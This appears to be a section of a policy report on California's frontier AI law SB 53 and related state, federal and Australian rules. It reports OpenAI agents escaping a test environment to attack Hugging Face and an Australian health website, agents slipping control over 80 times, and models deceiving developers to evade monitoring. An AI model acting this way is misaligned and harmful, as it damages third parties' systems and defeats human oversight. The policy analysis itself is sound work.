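| From founding or adoption to the first research output | Confidential information reached the AI Office from August 2025, about 14 months after adoption; no published evaluation of a named model has come to light | No dated public finding that clearly resulted from the code | No research output; the first standard covers management procedures |
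| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | Duties have bound developers since August 2025; no known fine or forced withdrawal by early December 2026 | Signatories must not proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable; no known case of holding one back because of the code | Voluntary; most of the duties they support apply from 2 December 2027 |

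## California's frontier AI law and those that followed

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was introduced. The EU took 63 months to get from its first proposal to rules it could enforce against frontier developers. However, SB 53 was California's second attempt, and companies must do much less to comply with it than to follow the EU's code of practice.

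### From veto to signature

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut down their most powerful models. It would also have made them liable if a model caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) quote his objection that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Newsom proposed that a working group write a report, and Stein and Harris compare this to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics.

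Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June, and in July Wiener added transparency duties for frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Stein and Harris had predicted that the report would stall any liability rules, and SB 53 has none. A July version required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not.

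How long did all this take? With the dates for SB 53 from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), there are at least four answers.

| Starting point | To signature on 29 September 2025 | To legal force on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | Nearly 20 months | Nearly 23 months |
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Introduction of SB 53, 7 January 2025 | Nearly 9 months | Nearly 12 months |
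| Addition of the transparency duties, July 2025 | Under 3 months | Under 6 months |

The shortest count is misleading because lawmakers had already spent most of 2024 debating how to regulate the same companies. The longest count better measures how long California took to regulate frontier AI after first trying. Even the longest is about a third of the time the EU took, but SB 53 passed partly because it dropped the provisions the companies had disliked most.

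### What developers have to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

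A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. A second California State Assembly committee analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. But the developer must follow whatever it writes. If it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or misleads the public about its compliance, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. It remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

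By the day it releases each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Google's delay of several weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably violate the law today.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four situations:

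- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

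OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting requirement is. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. Only the fourth situation might apply, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a model that breaks out of a test environment has not necessarily deceived anyone. One of the most alarming incidents of 2026 may therefore not have been reportable. The public found out because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

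Whistleblowers are another possible source of evidence. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

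However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that someone has switched off a monitoring system might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation, but possibly not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

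### The first year

California was not fully prepared for the first reports. In early 2026, the Office of Emergency Services still had no official reporting system and listed only contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

No count of the incidents that companies have reported under SB 53 is public. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, and the first anonymised summary from the state's Office of Emergency Services is due from 1 January 2027. The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The law requires only a summary, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these reports could describe the models'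 capabilities, uses, safeguards and oversight.

Published frameworks are easier to study. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. The study asked whether a reader could learn about each significant change from the company's own account of the revision. A change counted as partly announced if the account mentioned only the general type of commitment, for instance by saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive. For a revision with $M$ significant changes, of which the company left out $S$ and partly announced $P$, the share that readers could not properly identify is

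$$\frac{S+P}{M}.$$

Anthropic made 86 significant changes when it revised its main safety policy to version 3.0 in early 2026. The company's account of the revision left out 27 of them and only partly announced another 31, so 67 percent were not fully announced. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions for which companies published any account, 64 percent of changes were not fully announced. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one.

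The law has not visibly improved this. The share was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference. Zhu also relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude to classify the changes, and no one else coded them independently. The finding that companies leave many changes out is more reliable than the exact percentages.

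SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to list the changes. Zhu proposes requiring a complete list, which a marked-up copy of the old text would provide. Anthropic has published such copies for five of the seven revisions of its policy, though not for version 3.0.

xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, completed in June 2026, contains 44 significant changes, 24 of which weaken or remove a commitment. If they amount to a "material modification", a term that SB 53 does not define, xAI owed the public a justification. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law.

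The law has also led to some new documents. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older voluntary policy, and has issued four versions of it since December 2025. The company moved its commitments on security audits from the older policy to the new framework, which may have made them easier for the state to enforce. But it has withdrawn the first three versions, so readers can't check its account of what changed. Meta added 57 commitments to its own framework in 2026, more than any other company in the study, although it might have done so without the law.

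Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. They accept that companies have much of the expertise and should design their own safety practices, provided that government bodies can verify the results. A year after the law passed, they were still advising California on basic questions, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (Since working on the study, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.)

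Verification is the weakest part of the law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that there is no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this, since it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect companies or test models. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

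In February 2026, a watchdog outside the government made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had violated the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). No penalty under the law has come to light.

### The suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* both report two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful as well as unfair and fraudulent business practices, so Bonta could in principle use it to allege a breach of SB 53, but no account of the complaint says that he has.

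The available remedies may explain Bonta's choice. SB 53 provides only fines for developers that break its safety rules, whereas he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking fines, but they are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 known incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

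The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta had subpoenaed the company during his investigation. His office says OpenAI still has not answered some detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem is unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The case is at an early stage, but the public has already learned more about the number of incidents from the investigation and lawsuit than from SB 53's reporting system.

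A month after admitting responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach other organisations' security (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*). A year earlier, the company had warned Newsom about the cost of conflicting state rules.

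Newsom released his proposals two days after Bonta filed the suit. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Two of these ideas, outside checks and the ability to shut models down, were in the bill he vetoed in 2024. His proposals are not yet law, but he has signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors.

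### New York and Illinois

In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump issued an executive order intended to replace differing state AI rules with a national policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that states have continued to pass AI laws despite the order. Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The version passed in June would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's and requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents. It will take effect about 19 months after the legislature's vote, compared with less than four months for SB 53.

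New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California allows 15 days. A shorter deadline gives officials more time to warn others about a fast-moving attack, but only if the attack meets the law's definition of a reportable incident. The first report will also contain more guesses.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, addresses the gap in verification. It requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require them. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors at least a year sooner, but no law requires them to. Under both the law and the accord, audits will reveal little if auditors check companies only against standards the companies wrote themselves.

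The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports transparency laws like these as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Safety tests have changed quickly too. A list of required tests written in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots' answers and missed the danger of hundreds of agents breaking out of a test environment together.

### Three federal bills and an Australian plan

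Congress has moved slowly, apart from a brief period in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. But by September the bill had not had a hearing, and Obernolte complained of "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

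The draft's definition of an incident improved on the state laws' definitions in one respect, because it did not require actual harm, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have replaced the state frontier laws with a federal one.

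Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two other bills like it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
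| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Licensing: an advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | Binding safety standards, blocking releases, limits on how fast capabilities grow, required human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for research, because government scientists would see models before companies start using them themselves. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

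The bill's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt to a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, whereas Amodei's September 2026 warning about swarms of AI agents concerned the following 6 to 12 months. The delay would give the regulator time to hire scarce evaluators, but the evaluators could start making voluntary visits to companies while officials wrote the binding standards.

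Unless Congress passes the bills before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, and voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but it is unclear what lawmakers will do. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress.

Australia is responding to an incident of its own. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website in June 2026, and on 10 November the government announced that it would make safety protections compulsory for frontier developers. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

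- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government announced the plan about five months after the incident, but it has not published a draft law or start date, or defined "incident" or "frontier company". It has also agreed to explore limits on how officials could use what companies tell them about incidents and vulnerabilities. Such limits would address the Frontier Model Forum's concern that companies hide problems when a report can be used against them.

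### When companies lose interest

SB 53 mostly turns existing practice into a legal duty. Its findings state that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to convert voluntary commitments into public accountability. The law does not require developers to run a particular test or spend a minimum amount on safety research.

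SB 53 could have supported research more directly through CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give researchers outside the companies more of the computing power they need. The law provides for a group of experts to plan the cluster, but the planning depends on money from the legislature. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* showed no filing by August 2026.

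The laws may produce more research indirectly. Auditors in Illinois will need reliable ways to check a developer's safety claims, which should create paid work for people who develop evaluations. Regular reports also let researchers compare companies over time. Zhu could study revisions to companies' frameworks only because the companies had published them, though most began publishing them before any law required it.

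A developer that has made only a voluntary pledge could quietly stop testing whether its models help people make biological weapons. Under SB 53, it would first have to change its framework and publish the new version with a justification, and it would still have to report some assessment of catastrophic risks with each new model. The change would be easier to notice, and a false statement could lead to a fine. But the company could replace a month of expert testing with a short questionnaire and still comply with the law, as long as its framework didn't commit it to more.

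Anthropic's version 3.0 shows this weakness. After SB 53 took effect, the company loosened some of its unilateral commitments, though it was not abandoning safety research. It explained the changes, as the law required, but the law did nothing to preserve the commitments. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out. Zhu's figures show no such effect so far, as 78 percent of changes weakened a commitment before the law took effect and 72 percent did afterwards.

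SB 53 therefore does more to keep companies reporting than to keep them doing research. Lawmakers could strengthen it by requiring developers to test for a few named dangers, as the EU's code does, and letting an outside evaluator decide whether the tests were good enough. This would avoid prescribing methods that would soon be out of date.

### The four measurements

| Measurement | SB 53 |
|---|---|
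| From proposal to founding or adoption | 7 January to 29 September 2025: nearly 9 months. Counting from the introduction of the vetoed SB 1047 in February 2024: nearly 20 months |
| From there to working staff, money or legal force | 29 September 2025 to 1 January 2026: 3 months |
| From founding or adoption to the first research output | December 2025: 2 to 3 months to Anthropic's compliance framework, which describes procedures and contains no new findings. The state's first summary of incidents is due from January 2027, 15 months after adoption |
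| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | Large developers have had to follow their own frameworks since 1 January 2026, at most a month after Anthropic's appeared; no known penalty, or model held back because of the law, by early December 2026 |
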